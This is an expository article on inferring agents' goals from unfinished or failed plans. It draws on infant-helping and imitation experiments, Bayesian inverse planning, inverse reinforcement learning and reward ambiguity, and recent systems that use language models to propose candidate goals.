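# Inferring long-term goals from incomplete and failed plans

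## Goals, plans and the ways a plan can go unfinished

Goal inference is the task of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program, and the observer who infers the goal may be a person or a program. The task is easy when the observer sees the agent get what it wants. It is much harder when the observer's record stops early or the plan goes wrong, because the outcome the agent wanted then never appears in the record. This is the normal case for long undertakings such as raising a child or writing a body of work, since few observers watch long enough to see how they end. Psychologists have studied how people handle this problem, and computer scientists have written programs that attempt it. Most of their work uses one method, which is to model how an agent with a given goal would act and then reason backwards from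 the acts to the goal.

### Infants and failed actions

Children can infer some goals from failed actions before they can say much. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) gave 24 infants aged 18 months ten chances to help a man they had just met. In one task, he dropped a marker and could not reach it. In another, he bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet while trying to put magazines away. A book also slipped off a stack he was building, and a spoon fell through a hole in a box, where he groped for it, unaware of a flap in the side. Nobody rewarded or praised the children for helping. In six of the ten tasks, they helped significantly more often than they performed the same action in a matched control task, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average to help, and 84% of the helping came in the first ten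 seconds, before the man had looked at the child or mentioned his problem.

The control tasks matter most for goal inference. In the control for the marker task, the man threw the marker on the floor on purpose and then looked at it with a neutral face. The marker lay on the floor in both versions, but the children handed it back far more readily when he had dropped it by accident and was reaching for it. A child who judged only by where the marker ended up would have treated the two cases alike.

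The four tasks without a difference are harder to interpret. To help, a child must understand the goal, want to help and have some idea how, and a child who doesn't help may lack any of these. Warneken and Tomasello also tested three young chimpanzees, which reliably fetched out-of-reach objects for a familiar caretaker but did not reliably help with the other kinds of problem. The researchers suggest that an outstretched arm makes a goal unusually easy to see.

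*Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995), an older experiment, relied on imitation instead of kindness. Meltzoff divided 40 children aged 18 months into four groups of ten and showed them five objects built in his laboratory, so that no child could have seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart with a firm pull, and another was a box with a recessed button and a stick to push it. One group watched an adult perform the intended act. Another watched him try and fail three times, each time in a different way: his hand slipped off one end of the dumbbell and then the other, or the stick came down to the left of the button, to the right, and above it. He gave no sign of disappointment. One control group watched him handle the objects with no evident purpose, and the other saw no demonstration.

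Each child then had 20 seconds with each object. Children who had seen only failures produced the intended act with an average of 4.00 of the five objects. Those who had seen it done properly averaged 3.80, a difference well within chance. Children who had seen no demonstration averaged 1.20, and those who had watched the aimless handling averaged 1.00. On the videotapes, the children who had seen failures went more or less straight to the intended act. Toddlers also copy surface movements, since nine of the ten who watched the aimless handling reproduced at least one of its arbitrary gestures. But when the adult seemed to be trying to achieve something, they produced the result even though he had never shown it to them.

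Meltzoff then tested whether the movements alone would suggest the result. He built a device with pincers that gripped the dumbbell, pulled outwards and slipped off as the hand had done. Of 30 children who watched a person fail, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart; of 30 who watched the machine fail, 10% did. The experiment used only one toy and one odd-looking machine, so it cannot establish what about a person makes the difference, but it is strong evidence against the idea that the children were merely extending a motion through space. Meltzoff left open whether children of this age think of goals as mental states that cause behaviour, or have a simpler notion that develops into that one.

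### States, actions, plans and policies

To do what these children did, a program needs explicit definitions of its terms. Suppose a woman named Marta sets out on foot to post a parcel.

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, including where Marta is, whether she has the parcel, what time it is and whether the post office is open. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as walking a block north or waiting at the kerb. A *plan* is a sequence of actions worked out in advance, such as walking four blocks north, crossing the square and joining the queue. A *policy* assigns an action (or a probability for each possible action) to every state she might be in, including those where the road is closed or she has left the parcel on a wall. Her *goal* is the condition she is trying to bring about, in this case that the parcel is in the post,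 whether or not that ever happens.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action, and the modeler assumes the agent is trying to maximize the total. Marta's reward might be −1 for each block she walks before posting the parcel and 0 afterwards, so shorter routes give a higher total.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of choices made in sequence. It consists of states, actions, a reward function and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken, so the modeler must include in the state anything from the past that still matters. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes golf as an MDP. The state consists of the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. Every shot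 has a reward of −1, and the harder the shot, the less certain the player can be of where the ball will land.

### From actions back to goals

An MDP runs forwards, from a goal to the actions that would serve it. An observer has the actions and wants the goal, and Bayes' rule turns the model around:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right-hand side for every candidate goal and then rescales the results to add up to 1. P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability the observer gave that goal before seeing any actions. P(actions | goal) is the *likelihood*, the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted as this one did. The result is the *posterior*, the probability the observer gives each goal after seeing the actions. All of these probabilities are conditional on the situation, since what a walk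 round a wall suggests about the agent's goal depends on whether the wall has a gap.

An observed action changes the posterior over goals only if it is more likely under some goals than others. Baker and colleagues describe a head chef who sends a cook for two raw eggs. The eggs are equally useful for a frittata and a soufflé, so an observer who sees the errand learns nothing about which of the two the chef plans to make.

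The likelihood has to come from some account of how goals produce actions. A common choice is the *Boltzmann rule*, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value:

P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(β × Q(state, action))

Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes this action now and chooses well afterwards. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always picking the best option. An agent that follows the rule is *Boltzmann-rational*.

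Marta reaches a corner where she can go north or east. If she is heading for the post office, the walk is four blocks if she goes north and six if she goes east, so Q is −4 for north and −6 for east. If she is heading for the market, the values are reversed. With β = 1, the rule gives a probability of 0.88 that she turns north if she wants the post office and 0.12 if she wants the market. An observer who thinks the two goals equally likely before seeing her turn north would then give the post office a probability of 88%. An observer who started at 20% for the post office would move to 65%. If the observer takes Marta to be a careless walker, with β = 0.25, the same turn is weak evidence and raises the probability from 50% to only 62%.

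Under the Boltzmann rule, a mistake is a random slip. A Boltzmann-rational Marta has in effect already worked out the best route from every corner in town, but sometimes fails to take it. People also make mistakes because they did not think ahead. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who locks herself out of her house because she neglected to bring her keys. A random slip describes this poorly, and modelling it takes a boundedly rational planner, an agent that does only a limited amount of search before it acts.

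### Four records that look alike

For several reasons, an observer's record can end without showing the goal, and it can also include a goal the observer was not looking for.

| Record | Does the agent's goal hold at the end? | Could it still come about? | Is the agent still pursuing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished plan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Failed plan | No | No, or the chance has passed | Perhaps, if the agent has not noticed |
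| Abandoned plan | No | Yes | No |
| Completed plan for a different goal | Yes | It already has | No need |

A plan can be inefficient without failing. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, use a puzzle in which an agent collects keys to reach a gem behind locked doors. In one run the agent sets off without a key it will need and has to turn back for it, which is inefficient, but it can still get the gem. In another run the plan fails because the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, instead of collecting two other keys it needed, and it can then never reach the gem.

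The four can look alike to an observer. An observer sees Marta leave home with the parcel, take the shortest way to the square where the post office stands, and sit down on the bench outside with the parcel on her lap. The record stops there. If the office has closed for lunch and she is waiting for it to open, her plan is unfinished. If the parcel had to go today and the last collection has already left, the plan has failed. If the office is open but she decided on the way to keep what is in the parcel, and is resting before she walks home, she has abandoned the plan. If the parcel is a present for a friend who has agreed to meet her at the bench, she has arrived where she meant to be.

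The simplest way to infer an agent's goal is to assume it was the state the agent ended up in. Here that gives "to be sitting on the bench", which is right about the woman who is meeting her friend and wrong about the other three. More footage of the same bench would not help, because this method can only choose goals from among conditions that came about.

Bayes' rule does better because it uses the whole walk as evidence. Marta has the same goal and does nearly the same things in the unfinished, failed and abandoned versions, so an observer can infer that she wants to post the parcel without knowing which version is true. The woman meeting her friend is harder to distinguish, because the shortest route to the post office is also the shortest route to the bench. The walk is equally probable under both goals, so only the prior separates them. If Marta pulls the handle of the post-office door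 before sitting down, the record becomes much less probable under the goal of meeting a friend, because someone who came for the bench has no reason to make that detour. The failed pull is her most informative action of the morning. Meltzoff's children had similar evidence when they saw a hand slip off a dumbbell. Telling whether Marta is waiting, too late or no longer interested takes other evidence, such as her walking away while the door is open.

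These inferences depend on which explanations the observer's model allows. Baker and colleagues open with the example of a woman who is walking down a street when she stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to a single destination, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have dropped a letter in a mailbox and hurried off to her next errand. If the model gives her one fixed destination throughout, it can explain her turn only by a low β, meaning that she walks erratically. The other two explanations require a model in which goals can change or an errand can come first.

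### Three routes to the same problem

Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and machine learning have approached this problem differently. Early work on *plan recognition* in artificial intelligence, as Baker and colleagues recount, relied on logic. A program held a library of scripts and subtasks and checked whether the observed behaviour was sufficient or necessary for a particular goal. Later versions made these inferences probabilistic, but somebody had to supply the probability of each action given each goal, or estimate it from a large body of past behaviour. Baker and colleagues' approach, *inverse planning*, derives those probabilities from a general assumption that agents act more or less efficiently towards their goals, so it also applies in settings where the observer has never watched anyone before. They proposed it as an account of how people understand one another,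 and compared inferring a goal from an action to the way vision recovers a scene from an image.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. They wanted to use it to let a machine learn a skill from a demonstrator and to find out what reward a natural system is optimizing. Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, so they used rules of thumb to choose among them. Ramachandran and Amir later kept the whole range, using Bayes' rule to combine prior knowledge with the evidence of an expert's actions into a probability distribution over reward functions, in the same way that the rule is used to infer goals.

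Ng and Russell's definition does not allow for an agent that makes mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that plan recognition had a similar gap even after it adopted modern planning programs, because it scored actions on the assumption that the agent could always still reach its goal. Once the agent in their puzzle has wasted its key, such a method can no longer identify the gem as the agent's goal.

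## Deciding what to infer: a goal in the world or a reward to the agent

Before applying Bayes' rule, an observer has to decide whether to infer a goal or a reward. A goal is a condition of the world that the agent wants, such as Marta's parcel being in the post, while a reward is something the agent collects, such as one point for reaching the counter with the parcel. The two are interchangeable in small puzzles, but for long undertakings they can lead an observer to different conclusions about the same person.

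### Gems and parcels

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues represent a goal as a statement that is true or false in each state, such as has(gem) in their puzzle with the keys. They treat such a goal as equivalent to an *indicator reward function*, which gives a reward of 1 in states where the statement is true and 0 elsewhere. This works for the gem because only the agent can pick it up. The agent is therefore present when the statement becomes true and has just made it true, so an agent that wants the gem will make the same moves as one that wants the reward.

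Now suppose Marta wants her sister, who lives in another city, to have the parcel by Friday. Marta posts it on Tuesday. It arrives on Thursday, and her sister forgets to tell her. Marta's goal has been met, but she does not know it.

Whether an indicator reward captures this depends on how the modeler sets it up. In IRL, the agent's total reward, called its *return*, is a sum along its own trajectory, meaning the sequence of states it passes through and actions it takes. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the usual formula:

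G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Each R is the reward for taking an action in one state and ending up in the next. The number γ (gamma) is at most 1 and sets how much less a later reward counts. If the trajectory reaches a terminal state, the sum stops. A modeler who ends the trajectory when Marta gets home on Tuesday will therefore leave out the reward for Thursday's delivery, and in the model her trip to the post office will take effort and bring no benefit.

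The modeler could instead run the trajectory until Friday and include the parcel's location in the state. The indicator then gives a reward on Thursday even though Marta notices nothing, because the formula counts rewards whether or not the agent is aware of them. This restores the original goal, but the observer now has to track the parcel as well as Marta. It is also awkward to call the trajectory Marta's own if the goal comes true only after her death.

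Rewarding something closer to the agent, such as reaching the counter or hearing that the parcel has arrived, predicts different choices from rewarding the parcel's delivery. Suppose one courier delivers 99% of parcels but never confirms delivery, another delivers 95% and always confirms, and Marta's sister will forget to tell her that the parcel has come. If Marta wants her sister to have the parcel, she should use the first courier. If her reward comes from learning that it has arrived, her expected reward is 0 with the first courier and 0.95 with the second. If a reliable neighbour offers to post the parcel, Marta will hand it over if she wants it posted, but will keep walking if she wants to reach the counter. An observer who sees only an ordinary walk to the post office cannot tell which she wants.

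### Reward and pleasure

In IRL, a reward is only a number that the observer fits to the agent's choices, although the word suggests something the agent enjoys. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separated two meanings of "utility" that economists had treated as one. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in a decision, which economists infer from people's choices and then use to explain those choices. *Experienced utility* is how pleasant or painful the outcome is, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility".

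Their first example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities. A reward function fitted to his choices would assign both the same reward.

People with normal memories can show a similar gap. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial was the same but continued for another 30 seconds, during which the experimenter secretly let the water warm to 15°C. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the long one, including 17 of the 21 whose pain had clearly eased towards the end. All of them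 took their hands out as soon as they were allowed to, so they did not enjoy the extra half-minute. They seem to have compared their memories of the trials, which depended on the worst moment and the ending and hardly at all on the duration. When people in other experiments chose between descriptions of a long and a short trial, they almost always avoided the extra pain.

A reward function fitted to the cold-water choices has to rank the long trial above the short one. It would correctly predict what most of these people choose next, but anyone who read it as a record of how they felt would wrongly conclude that the extra 30 seconds of pain improved the experience. The experiments show that choices alone cannot establish what an experience was like. Because they used brief episodes in which people had little to do, they don't show how much choices and experience differ when people pursue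 their own plans.

To infer experienced utility from decision utility, the observer must assume that the agent is trying to have the best experience and can correctly judge which option will provide it. The man with the toasters doesn't meet the second condition. Marta may not meet the first, since she might walk through the rain to post a present without expecting to enjoy any part of it. Kahneman and colleagues recommend measuring experience directly, for example by asking people to report their pain or pleasure as it happens. Theories of well-being differ on how much either kind of utility has to do with a person's well-being.

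### Many rewards, one behaviour

Even an observer who wants only decision utility has to choose among the many reward functions that fit the same behaviour. The simplest assigns zero reward to everything. Every policy then earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the agent's own. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to IRL, points out that this makes the all-zero reward a possible solution to every IRL problem.

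That is true if the observer assumes only that the agent behaved optimally. Under the Boltzmann rule, an agent with no rewards chooses at random. If Marta turns north on five mornings in a row, the probability of this is about 0.03 under the all-zero reward. It is about 0.53 under the goal of reaching the post office, which made each turn north 88% likely, so the observer can soon discard the all-zero reward.

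A subtler ambiguity survives the Boltzmann rule. *Potential shaping* changes a reward function by assigning an arbitrary number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, with zero for terminal states. The new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent's reward increases by the potential of the state it enters and decreases by the potential of the state it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this adjustment never changes which policy is optimal. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the rewards except rescaling can alter the optimal policy.

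Suppose a town has three states: home, the square and the post office, where the trip ends. Marta can walk from home to the post office through the square or go directly by a muddy lane. Let γ = 1, and let the potential be 10 at the square and 0 at the other two places.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to square | −1 | −1 + 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Square to post office | −1 | −1 + 0 − 10 = −11 |
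| Home to post office by the lane | −3 | −3 + 0 − 0 = −3 |
| Waiting in the square | −1 | −1 + 10 − 10 = −1 |

Under either reward function, Marta loses 2 points in total by going through the square and 3 by taking the lane, so she should go through the square. But the first function suggests someone who doesn't like walking, while the second seems to describe someone who loves arriving in the square and dreads the post office. Even under the second function, she has no reason to linger in the square, because waiting there loses her as many points as before, and if she goes home to arrive again, she loses the 10 points she gained the first time.

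Marta's mistakes do not help the observer here, because shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and the Boltzmann rule depends only on the differences between those values. If the observer knows β, Marta's mistakes do show how strongly she prefers one option to another. For example, doubling all the rewards leaves the best route unchanged but raises the probability that she turns north from 0.88 to 0.98.

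Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what remains ambiguous about an agent's reward with unlimited data. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with known β, the only changes to the reward that an observer cannot detect are potential shaping and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a closely related result to continuous states and actions. It shows that, in a fixed environment, the observer can recover the reward only up to shaping and changes to the reward in situations that the agent has no chance of encountering.

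Moving reward between outcomes can replace a goal in the world with a reward for acting, without changing behaviour until the odds of success change. Suppose the post delivers 90% of parcels. One version of Marta gets 10 points if the parcel arrives and none if it is lost. Another gets 9 points for posting it, whether or not it arrives. Posting is worth 9 points to both, so they behave identically as long as the delivery rate stays the same. If a strike cuts deliveries to 50%, posting is worth 5 points to the first and still 9 to the second, so if the trip takes away 7 points, only the second will go. An observer who had watched either version for years before the strike could not have predicted whether she would go. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, if rewards can depend on outcomes, a reward function learned in one environment may be almost unconstrained in another where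 the same actions have different chances of success.

Data from several environments can therefore remove ambiguity that more data from one environment cannot. Asking people to compare fragments of behaviour can also help. In theory, unlimited comparisons between fragments as short as one step would determine the reward of every possible step, because someone with the shaped rewards would say she preferred walking to the square over doing nothing. Skalse and colleagues caution that this result depends heavily on the exact pattern of people's errors.

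### What restricting the candidates to goals assumes

An observer can also avoid much of this ambiguity by considering only goals. If every candidate reward function rewards one condition and subtracts a fixed amount for each step, this excludes the all-zero reward and the rewards of the woman who loves the square and dreads the post office. Some goals will still be impossible to tell apart from a given record, as the post office and the bench outside it were.

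In return, the observer assumes that the agent cares only about reaching the goal efficiently. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), which infers goals from an open-ended range of possibilities, scores each action by the estimated length of the shortest path that starts with it and reaches the goal. If Marta regularly takes a six-block route along the river instead of the four-block route through town, the observer has to call her careless or look for another goal by the river. With β = 1, the model gives the river route a probability of 0.12 each time. A reward function could add 3 points for the river, which raises the probability to 0.73 and is probably closer to the truth.

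A plain goal is also either met or not met, so it cannot represent that Marta would like the parcel to arrive by Friday but would settle for Monday, or how much extra she would pay for faster service. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' system accepts numerical reward functions as candidates for such cases, but more of the ambiguity returns as the modeler uses them more freely.

### Inferring how an agent ranks its values

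In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) infer how much weight an agent gives to each of several values, which is more general than inferring a goal or a single reward function. Their model gives every action a separate reward for each value and adds these rewards up using the agent's weights. If the values were speed and quiet, for example, Marta's choice of the river route would suggest that she gives quiet more weight.

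Besides a record of what the agent did, this requires someone to first supply a list of the relevant values. The program then uses demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of trajectories to learn what each value means in practice and how the agent weighs them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulations of firefighting and of route choices in a road network based on Shanghai's. In the road network, the values were correlated, which made the weights harder to learn. If all the quiet streets in Marta's town were also the fastest, it would be hard to tell from her walks whether she cared more about quiet or speed.

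### Choosing a target

What the observer should infer depends on how it will use the answer. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward function that differs from a person's real preferences can be good enough for imitating that person, but not for finding out those preferences. An imitator may not even need a reward function, since it can learn the person's policy directly. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, warn that a copied policy may be of little use when the machine faces different tasks or has different actions available, as a self-driving car does compared with a driver in the 1930s.

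| Purpose | What to infer | What the observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Help someone complete an unfinished plan | A goal, written as a condition of the world | Their actions so far and a list of possible goals |
| Copy a skill in the same environment | A policy, or any reward function that produces it | Demonstrations |
| Act for someone in a new environment | A reward function | Behaviour in several environments, and preferably comparisons too |
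| Predict how someone will trade one value against another | Weights on values | A list of values, demonstrations and comparisons |
| Find out how an episode felt | Experienced utility | Reports made during the episode |

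## Drawing up the goals to consider

An observer needs to list the possible goals before using Bayes' rule to infer one, because the rule only divides a total probability of 1 among the goals on the list. Leaving a goal off has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise.

Researchers often write the list of possible goals by hand. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their system with lists of three gems in the key puzzle, five words that an agent might be spelling with lettered blocks, and 20 combinations of attacks on up to ten computer servers. They gave every goal on a list the same prior. The agent's real goal was always on the list, which nobody can guarantee outside a test.

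### When the true goal is missing

Suppose the observer's list contains only the post office, four blocks north of Marta's house, and the market, four blocks east. Marta is returning a book to the library, three blocks north and three blocks west of her house. She walks three blocks north, which leaves her one block short of the post office, then turns west and walks two more blocks.

With β = 1, each block north again has a probability of 0.88 if she wants the post office and 0.12 if she wants the market. Each block west has a probability of 0.12 if she wants the post office and 0.5 if she wants the market, because continuing north would take her just as far out of her way to the market. Multiplying these gives the whole walk a probability of about 0.01 if she wants the post office and 0.0004 if she wants the market. The posterior for the post office is therefore 96%, although she has just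 walked away from it. When she reaches the library door one block later, the posterior is still 85%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it only compares the post office with the market. If the goal is the library, the first five blocks have a probability of 0.53. If the observer had listed the library with an equal prior, the library's posterior would have been 98% after those five blocks.

The same error can make a robot misbehave. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm to keep it further away from her. The robot's program cannot represent that wish, so it treats the push as evidence about something else and changes the robot's behaviour in a way she did not intend.

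An observer can also have the true goal on the list and discard it too early. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), language models had to choose among supplied goals after seeing a few moves in a block-stacking task. In one case, a model cut 21 candidates to eight and eliminated the true goal because it did not prominently involve the block the model had focused on. In another, a model gave every candidate the same probability because one move had not separated them, which was not very useful but kept the true goal on the list.

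### Building goals from parts

A *grammar*, or set of rules for constructing goals, can widen the list. In a grammar of errands, going to a place might count as a goal, and so might doing one errand and then another. With ten places in town, these rules give 10 single errands, 90 ordered pairs and 720 ordered triples. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested grammars or programs as the next step for their system, since people's goals are unlimited in number and often serve further goals.

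*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) shows that programs can represent goals people invent. The researchers collected single-player games that people had made up and translated each into a short program that calculates a score from a record of someone's behaviour. The programs share parts and can require that one thing happen before another. The researchers' model recombined such parts to produce new games, and its internal scores predicted which ones people would find more fun and more human-like. This method generates plausible goals, but an observer would still have to work out which of them a particular agent was pursuing.

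The observer has to simulate a planner for every goal on the list, which soon takes a lot of computation. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* notes that the computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals, but that this number can grow very quickly. For example, a set of nine to eleven lettered blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words.

### Letting the actions suggest goals

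*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* uses the agent's actions to suggest goals, so the program doesn't have to go through every possible goal. The agent is stacking lettered blocks to spell an unknown word. After each move, the program completes the stack the agent has just built into likely words, using statistics on which letters tend to follow which. If the stack doesn't look like part of a word, the program considers whether the agent was trying to reach a block underneath.

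A suggested word has to fit the agent's moves as well as the letters. Someone who sees *i* placed on top of *n* and *k* may think of "pink". If the agent then puts *t* on top of *p*, "pink" still fits the letters *i-n-k*, but a person spelling it would not have covered the *p*. The program therefore simulates a planner for each suggested word and scores the word by how well that planner predicts the moves so far. It also divides the score by the probability of having suggested the word, so that a word does not gain an advantage just because it was likely to be suggested. It keeps a small set of words and repeats the process after the next move, a technique called a *particle filter*.

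To compare the program with people, the researchers had 100 participants each watch eight of 16 block-stacking scenarios. Participants could guess any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, and add or remove guesses as they watched. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of guesses from 0 for none to 1 for identical. The overlap between two halves of the participants was 0.44. The program's overlap with people was 0.35 when it kept only two words at a time. Exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and completing words without simulating a planner scored 0.30 to 0.32.

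Those margins are narrow, but when the obvious word didn't fit the agent's moves, both the people and the combined program were considerably more accurate than the program that only completed words. For example, after the agent stacked *m* on *f*, both correctly rated "take" as more likely than "make" or "fake".

Working from a few suggestions can also make wrong guesses persist. In one scenario, the early moves pointed misleadingly to "atom" and "custom", and both the people and the two-word program kept those guesses for too long. The researchers excluded 36 of the 800 responses because the participant never changed a guess, and 139 because the participant never removed one, so the results describe people who revised their lists.

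### Using language models to propose goals

Letter statistics can be used to propose words as possible goals, but not errands. Language models can propose goals in many more settings because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people do and why. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025), by Ying, Truong and colleagues, a language model turns a description of a situation into a formal model of the environment and the agent, including the agent's possible goals. A separate program then gives those goals equal priors and scores them by inverse planning.

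Ying and colleagues tried this on five versions of the puzzle with keys and gems, some with unusual rules such as keys that open a door of a different colour. The resulting judgments correlated with people's at 0.74 to 0.79, about as high as the correlation between two halves of the participants. When the same language model wrote the formal models but estimated the probabilities itself, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. For OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model current at the time, they ranged from 0.52 to 0.81 without the inverse-planning program.

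This is good evidence for using a planner to do the scoring, but weaker evidence that a language model can generate a missing goal, because the instructions already specified that the player was trying to reach one of several gems.

In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) tested how much worse a robot performs without a list of possible goals. A simulated cook stated a broad preference, such as something sweet for breakfast, and made one of 30 recipes with the robot's help. A language model proposed dishes, dropped or added some after each step, and scored them by how well they matched the cook's words and actions. Over 967 trials, the robot's first choice of dish was right at 62.5% of steps when it had all 30 recipes and 57.5% when it had to come up with the dishes itself. The larger effect was on unnecessary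 steps, which rose from 1.9 to 4.9 per meal without the list.

The robot could also ask a question, such as whether the cook wanted red or white sauce, when it was uncertain enough to justify interrupting. When it asked about two questions per meal, its first choice was right at 75% to 79% of steps, even without the recipe list. But the simulation left out much of what makes real plans hard to infer, because the cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds.

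### Inferring goals as programs

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a language model to propose goals written as programs. A robot sees a person do a task one to three times, without being told what the task is. The model, which handles both images and text, then writes short programs that might describe the task, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size". Each program turns a new scene into instructions for a planner, so the robot can do the same task with different objects.

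To score a program, the system first checks whether the demonstration achieved the goal the program specifies. It then compares the demonstrator's strategy with other ways of doing the same task, since a detour suggests an extra goal only if a more direct route was available. It also raises the score for precision. If someone moves a mug to a coaster and keeps it upright, "keep the mug upright" is a better explanation when most other easy ways of moving the mug would have tipped it. The system returns the scores to the model, which revises its programs for another round.

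On simulated tasks that mainly involved moving objects to particular places, the system succeeded in 59% of new scenes after three demonstrations. When the model revised its programs without the planner's scores, the system succeeded in 22%. On a real robot arm, the full system worked out the intended task in three of four cases, and the robot's planned actions would have achieved it in 57% of new scenes after three demonstrations. Without the planner's scores, that rate fell to 10%.

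The first check gives a probability of zero to any program whose goal the demonstration did not achieve. The system therefore could never infer from failed attempts that Meltzoff's adult wanted to pull the dumbbell apart, however many programs it considered. It also scores only the programs that the model proposes, so the true goal may be missing. A goal that takes shape over years is harder still to include, because even the agent could not have listed it at the start.

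### Why the prior matters more when a plan is cut short

Every longer list of goals also needs priors, which affect the answer more when the record is short. Suppose Marta is going to the post office, and two observers consider only the post office and the market. One thinks the two are equally likely. The other knows that she seldom posts anything and gives the post office 5%. Each block she goes north multiplies the odds in favour of the post office by 7.4.

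| Record ends after | Posterior if the prior is 50% | Posterior if the prior is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No blocks | 50% | 5% |
| One block north | 88% | 28% |
| Four blocks north | Over 99% | 99% |

If the record stops after one block, the observers still disagree about where she was probably going, even though they saw the same thing. Someone inferring a goal from an unfinished plan should therefore state their prior and check whether a different reasonable prior would change the conclusion.

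Equal priors depend on how the observer divides up the list of goals, so they are not a neutral choice. If the observer splits one of two entries, "go to the post office", into "post a parcel" and "buy stamps", the prior probability that Marta is going there rises from one half to two thirds.

Frequencies from ordinary life can mislead too. In the block-stacking study, priors taken directly from word frequencies in written English matched people's guesses poorly. Flattening those frequencies, so that rare words became more likely, improved the match. People seem to expect a wider range of words in a game than in everyday writing. For goals written as programs, Zandonati and colleagues' system can use a prior that favours shorter programs, which makes it less likely to choose an elaborate goal that fits one demonstration by accident.

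### Checking whether the list is long enough

A simple precaution is to add "none of these" to the list. Like the other entries, it needs a likelihood, and the easiest way to get one is to assume an agent that picks at random, which gives each of Marta's turns a probability of 0.5. Suppose the observer of her library trip starts with 10% on "none of these" and 45% each on the post office and the market. The probability of "none of these" rises to 41% after five blocks and 72% at the library door. The observer still doesn't know where she was going, but now has reason to look for more goals.

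It also helps to check how well the best goal predicts the actions, not only how far it is ahead of the others. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this by inferring β along with what the person wants. If no candidate explains the person's behaviour, every candidate needs a low β, which means treating the person's choices as close to random. They suggest that a robot should stop and ask for clarification when the most probable β is below a set threshold for every candidate.

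Their robot arm carried cups from a shelf to a table, and its program could represent a preference for moving efficiently, staying close to the table or avoiding a laptop. When a person gave a slightly clumsy demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table, the program identified the preference with a moderately high β. Another demonstration, simulated and flawless, kept the cup away from the person's body. The program could not represent that preference, and it spread its probability across all the candidates at the lowest values of β.

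Marta's library trip would trigger the same warning. By the time she reaches the door, she has made three turns towards the post office and three away from it, so the best-fitting β for that goal is 0, as it is for the market.

Both checks work less well when the list is very flexible. Bobu and colleagues point out that a large enough set of candidates will usually include something that fits a given action fairly well, so a missing goal can look like ordinary human error. Only more varied evidence will reveal that the goal is missing, and a plan that was cut short may not provide any. The fit can also be poor when the goal is on the list but the observer misunderstands how the agent plans, as could happen with the agent that wasted its key in the gem puzzle.

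## Modelling an agent whose plans can fail

To work out how probable an agent's actions are under each goal, an observer needs a model of how the agent plans. Under two widely used models, a mistake that puts a goal permanently out of reach counts as evidence that the agent never wanted that goal. If the model allows for an agent that looks only a short way ahead, the same mistake can be strong evidence that the agent did want it.

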